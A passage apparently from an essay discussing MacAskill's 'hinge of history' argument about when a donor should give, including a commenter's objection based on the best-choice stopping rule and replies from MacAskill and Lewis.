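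His example also assumes that the donor will recognize the best year when it comes. One commenter asked what the donor should do if the most attractive opportunity so far appears in year 19. In the standard puzzle about choosing the best of 70 candidates who arrive in random order, one should pass over about the first 26 and then take the first who is better than all of them. By that rule, the donor in year 19 should keep waiting, even if no later year is as good. The commenter found it odd to think that people have too little evidence to recognize a good opportunity now but to expect them to recognize one later. MacAskill answers that knowledge grows, and that he can imagine evidence that would make him confident he was living at the hinge. Lewis suggested that history may never provide enough evidence for anyone to tell.
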